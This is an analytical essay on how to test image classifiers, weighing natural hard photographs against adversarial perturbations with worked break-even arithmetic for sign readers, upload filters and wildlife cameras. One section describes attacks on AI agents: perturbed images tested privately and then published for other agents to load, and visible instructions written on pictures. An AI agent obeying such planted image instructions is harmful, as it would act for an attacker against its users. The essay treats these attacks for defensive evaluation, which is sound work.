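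*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 100,000 trained models, reports that methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with others, even when designed for only one. This gives some support to ranking models on any reasonable set of shifted images. But several shifts at once usually harmed performance more than one did. For example, a new camera-trap site brings both unfamiliar backgrounds and a different mix of common and rare animals. A test with a single kind of shift is therefore likely to understate how often a model will fail.

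### Predicting accuracy without labels

Developers often have unlabelled images from the field. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods that estimate a model's accuracy on such images, for example from its confidence or from how often it agrees with other models. The paper called a method effective on a dataset if the method's rank correlation with true accuracy was above 0.7.

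| Test images | What differs from training | Effective methods, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial noise, blur and similar damage | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 9 |
| ObjectNet | Viewpoint and setting | 5 |
| ImageNet-A | Selected for a model's errors | 1 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays of ill women | Patient group | 1 |
| iWildCam | Camera-trap location | 0 |
| TerraInc | Camera-trap location | 0 |

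The method that worked on ImageNet-A measures how often a model keeps its answer when an image is altered in small, ordinary ways. Stability under small, though not worst-case, changes therefore gives some indication of accuracy on hard photographs. The same method's correlations were only 0.54 and 0.36 on the two camera-trap sets. On the chest X-rays, six of the ten methods had negative correlations, so a hospital relying on one of them would have tended to pick the worse models.

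Detecting that accuracy has fallen may be easier than ranking models. *Suitability Filter* (2025) describes a statistical check of whether a model is less accurate on a user's data than on its test data. In about 8,400 trials on satellite images where accuracy had dropped by more than three points, the model never passed the check.

### The case for natural examples

The argument for testing with natural adversarial examples has three premises:

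1. Most failures in use happen on images that nobody has altered.
2. Photographs that fool one model reveal weaknesses that other models share.
3. A model that does better on such photographs will fail less often in use.

The driving record supports the claim about unaltered images, since nobody tampered with the roads where FSD failed to detect other cars. The known attacks on real systems are also mostly crude. But unaltered images include far more than clear web photographs of a single object, and the crashes happened in conditions that ImageNet-A leaves out.

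The claim about shared weaknesses held for the networks of 2019 but is much weaker now, because ImageNet-A consists of images that fooled ResNet-50, and recent models classify most of them correctly. A developer could collect new photographs that a current model misclassifies, but that would not explain why the model fails on them. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation images and found 1,892 that all of them got wrong. Among the 1,833 with a clear verdict from human annotators, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything present.

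Somebody therefore has to sort the failures. Guo cites earlier work that labelled images by factors such as pose and object size and traced many errors to them. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) sorts failures by object and background, using 40 classifiers with a wide range of ImageNet accuracies. Three pairings passed its threshold for difficulty on both of its image sets: cats on concrete walls, airplanes against the sky and airplanes against clouds. A description such as "cats on concrete walls" is more useful to a developer than a set of misclassified photographs, because it also applies to new pictures. The airplane results also suggest that guessing the difficult pairings is unreliable, since few people would have listed the sky as a difficult background for an airplane.

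The step from a better score to fewer failures is the weakest premise, because filtering discards the base rate, the share of hard images among all images. Suppose model A gets 40% of hard photographs and 3% of other images wrong, while model B gets 60% and 1% wrong. If a share h of the images in use is hard, A makes fewer errors only when

0.40h + 0.03(1 − h) < 0.60h + 0.01(1 − h)

which gives h > 9.1%. A wins on the filtered test, but B is the better choice wherever hard photographs are rarer than that. ImageNet-A gives no value for h, and the builders' counts for dragonflies would not carry over to a dashboard camera. A test built from a random sample of images in use, with the number discarded at each stage, would keep the base rate.

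### The case for perturbations

Frequency matters less when an attacker chooses the input. An image that appears once in a million uploads is a negligible risk until someone learns that the classifier gets it wrong and sends it every day. A robustness certificate covers every perturbation within the budget, however rare, and accuracy under a strong attack at least measures performance on the worst perturbations the attack found. Natural test sets provide no comparable worst-case measure, because nobody can list all the photographs that might exist.

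Fog, a new background and a sticker on a sign all change an image far more than the usual perturbation budgets allow, so a network with a perfect robustness certificate could still miss a car in fog. A norm-bounded attack identifies the exact input that fails, a clean image plus a small computed change, but this is useful only to developers who expect such inputs. It also can't show how often these failures will occur, because that depends on how many people attack the system.

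The argument is stronger when an attacker has repeated access, because a low average error rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as browsing the web or handling email, may be the most important case. They read images from strangers, and many run on the same few models. An attacker can therefore test an altered image privately on an agent of the same kind, publish it once, and wait for other people's agents to load it. Jia and colleagues' transferred perturbations fooled closed models of 2026 in most cases. Getting an agent to take a harmful action is harder than getting it to misdescribe a picture, but those success rates are too high for developers to ignore.

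Attackers of agents also have simpler options, such as writing visible instructions on pictures, as Microsoft's testers did. Robustness to small pixel changes doesn't protect against these instructions, because the model reads the text correctly. Developers of agents need to test with both perturbations and visible instructions.

### When a robust model pays

Goodfellow's method of weighing a defence by how often attackers are present leads to a general formula. Let p be the attacked share, L the accuracy that the robust model loses on other images, and G the accuracy that it gains on attacked ones. The robust model makes fewer errors overall when its gain exceeds its loss:

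pG > (1 − p)L

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(L + G) > L, so the break-even share is

p* = L / (L + G)

In Hendrycks and colleagues' 2020 experiment, PGD training cost 7.34 points on ordinary photographs. If we assume that it gained 50 points under attack,

p* = 7.34 / (7.34 + 50) = 12.8%

Attackers would have to supply more than one image in eight.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a plot comparing an undefended model with one trained on PGD perturbations and one trained with ALP, a variant of adversarial training. The ALP model does better than the undefended one when attackers supply at least 7.1% of the images, a lower threshold than in the example above. At this threshold, the ALP model gains about 13 points under attack for each point it loses on other images, compared with 6.8 in that example.

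The PGD-trained model in the plot is never the best choice, although it can look like a sensible compromise because it is more accurate than ALP on ordinary images and more accurate than the undefended model under attack. Each model's overall accuracy changes linearly with p, and at every value of p at least one of the other two models is more accurate than the PGD-trained model.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If a successful attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold becomes L / (L + kG). The plotted results are for a ten-step attack, and a stronger one might reduce the measured gain. Some attackers would also switch to visible changes once small ones stopped working, and the defence doesn't help on those images. The table starts from the 12.8% example and changes one assumption at a time.

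| Assumption | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|
| 7.34 points lost, 50 gained | 12.8% |
| A stronger attack reduces the gain to 20 points | 26.8% |
| Half of the attackers switch to changes that the defence does not stop | 22.7% |
| A successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error | 1.4% |

Hard natural photographs raise the threshold further if adversarial training does more harm on them than on ordinary ones. Suppose they make up a share q of all images and the robust model loses H points on them. The condition becomes

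p(L + G) > L + q(H − L)

In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, adversarial training lowered ConvNeXt-L's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 27.2 points on ImageNet-A. If we assume that it raises accuracy on attacked images by 60 points, it improves overall accuracy only when more than 9.4% of images are attacked and the rest are ordinary. If a tenth of all images resemble ImageNet-A, that threshold rises to 12.5%.

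Large models and high stakes change the picture. Suppose an agent meets one attacked image in 10,000. ΔCLIP, with its loss of 1.8 points and gain of 60.0, then pays if a successful attack costs at least

k = (0.9999 × 1.8) / (0.0001 × 60.0) ≈ 300

times as much as an ordinary error. For an agent that can send money or delete files, that is quite plausible. For one that sorts holiday pictures it is not.

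### A road-sign reader

A carmaker choosing a traffic-sign recognition model should rank the candidates on labelled frames recorded by its own cameras on roads where it will sell the car. The field studies suggest that web photographs are a poor substitute.

The carmaker can name the failures by sorting those frames by condition, such as glare, fog, dust, dirt on the lens, or damaged signs. Some conditions are harder to think of. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shops sell shirts printed with speed-limit signs, so a pedestrian can wear a legible sign that does not apply to the road.

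The share of each condition then gives the frequency. Suppose glare affects 2% of sign encounters and the reader gets 30% of those wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. The overall error rate is

0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.58%

Glare is present in only one encounter in 50 but accounts for 38% of the errors. The carmaker also needs to sample rare conditions separately. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in glare is below 1%, it needs about 300 independent glare encounters with no errors, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. A random sample would need about 15,000 encounters to include that many with glare.

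The FSD record suggests also testing whether the car detects when its camera's view is poor and warns the driver in time. Pixel attacks are the lowest testing priority, because few people are likely to attack road signs. Those who do can only change what the camera captures, so driving past printed patterns is a better test than altering image files. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that withstands invisible changes but misreads ordinary signs more often. The break-even calculation supports them unless a successful attack is far more harmful than an ordinary misreading.

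### An upload filter

A filter that blocks prohibited pictures faces attackers from its first day, and they can try repeatedly. The attacked share should be measured as a fraction of prohibited uploads, where it may be high, rather than of all uploads, where it is tiny. But p should include only attacks that the defence would stop. If half of the prohibited pictures have visible noise, cropping or blur, and 2% have a small computed perturbation, then p is 2% for a defence against small perturbations, well below 12.8%.

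The main test should therefore be a contest in which testers try to get prohibited pictures past each filter. They should start from a range of such pictures, since Gilmer and colleagues note that an attacker could start from any of them, and try unmodified pictures, visible edits and computed changes. The filter that takes the most attempts to beat ranks first. If the site bans an account after one blocked upload, an attacker needs 50 accounts on average to beat a filter that misses 2% of attempts, and 25 to beat one that misses 4%. The contest should include white-box pixel attacks if the filter uses a public model, because attackers can then practise on a copy.

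Ordinary images still matter, because nearly all uploads are permitted. Suppose one upload in 1,000 is prohibited, and the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million uploads, it blocks 950 prohibited pictures and 9,990 permitted ones. If adversarial training raised the false-block rate to 2%, it would block another 9,990 permitted pictures. Hard natural photographs of permitted things, such as medical images or classical paintings, help find these errors, and a random sample of uploads shows how common they are. Reviewers also need to check a sample of accepted pictures, because successful attacks do not appear among the blocked ones.

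### A wildlife camera

A camera that counts animals in a forest normally has no attacker. Without one, any accuracy lost to adversarial training brings no benefit, and pixel attacks test for a risk the ecologist doesn't face. ImageNet-A is not a much better test, because its photographers usually framed the animal, while a camera trap often catches only part of one at night.

The ecologist should rank models on labelled images from the new site. Fang and colleagues trained and tested on the same camera locations, so their camera-trap scores may be too optimistic for a new forest. Methods that avoid labelling failed on both camera-trap sets in ODP-Bench. Labelling 400 random images is enough to estimate an accuracy near 90% to within about three percentage points.

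Overall accuracy from another site does not give the frequency of errors, because the mix of species differs. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), which tests several camera-trap classifiers on new data, limits the number of images per species and recommends comparing recall, the share of each species' images that a model identifies correctly. An ecologist can then weight the recalls by the local mix of animals. Suppose a model has a recall of 95% for deer and 60% for badgers. Where deer make up 90% of the pictures, it is right on

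0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

of them, and where they make up 30%, on 70.5%. The model is the same in both places.

Measuring recall for a rare animal requires a separate search. If lynx appear in one picture in 500, a random sample of 400 will probably contain one or none. The ecologist has to find lynx pictures without using the model's answers, because a search that relies on the model would miss the lynx that the model misses.
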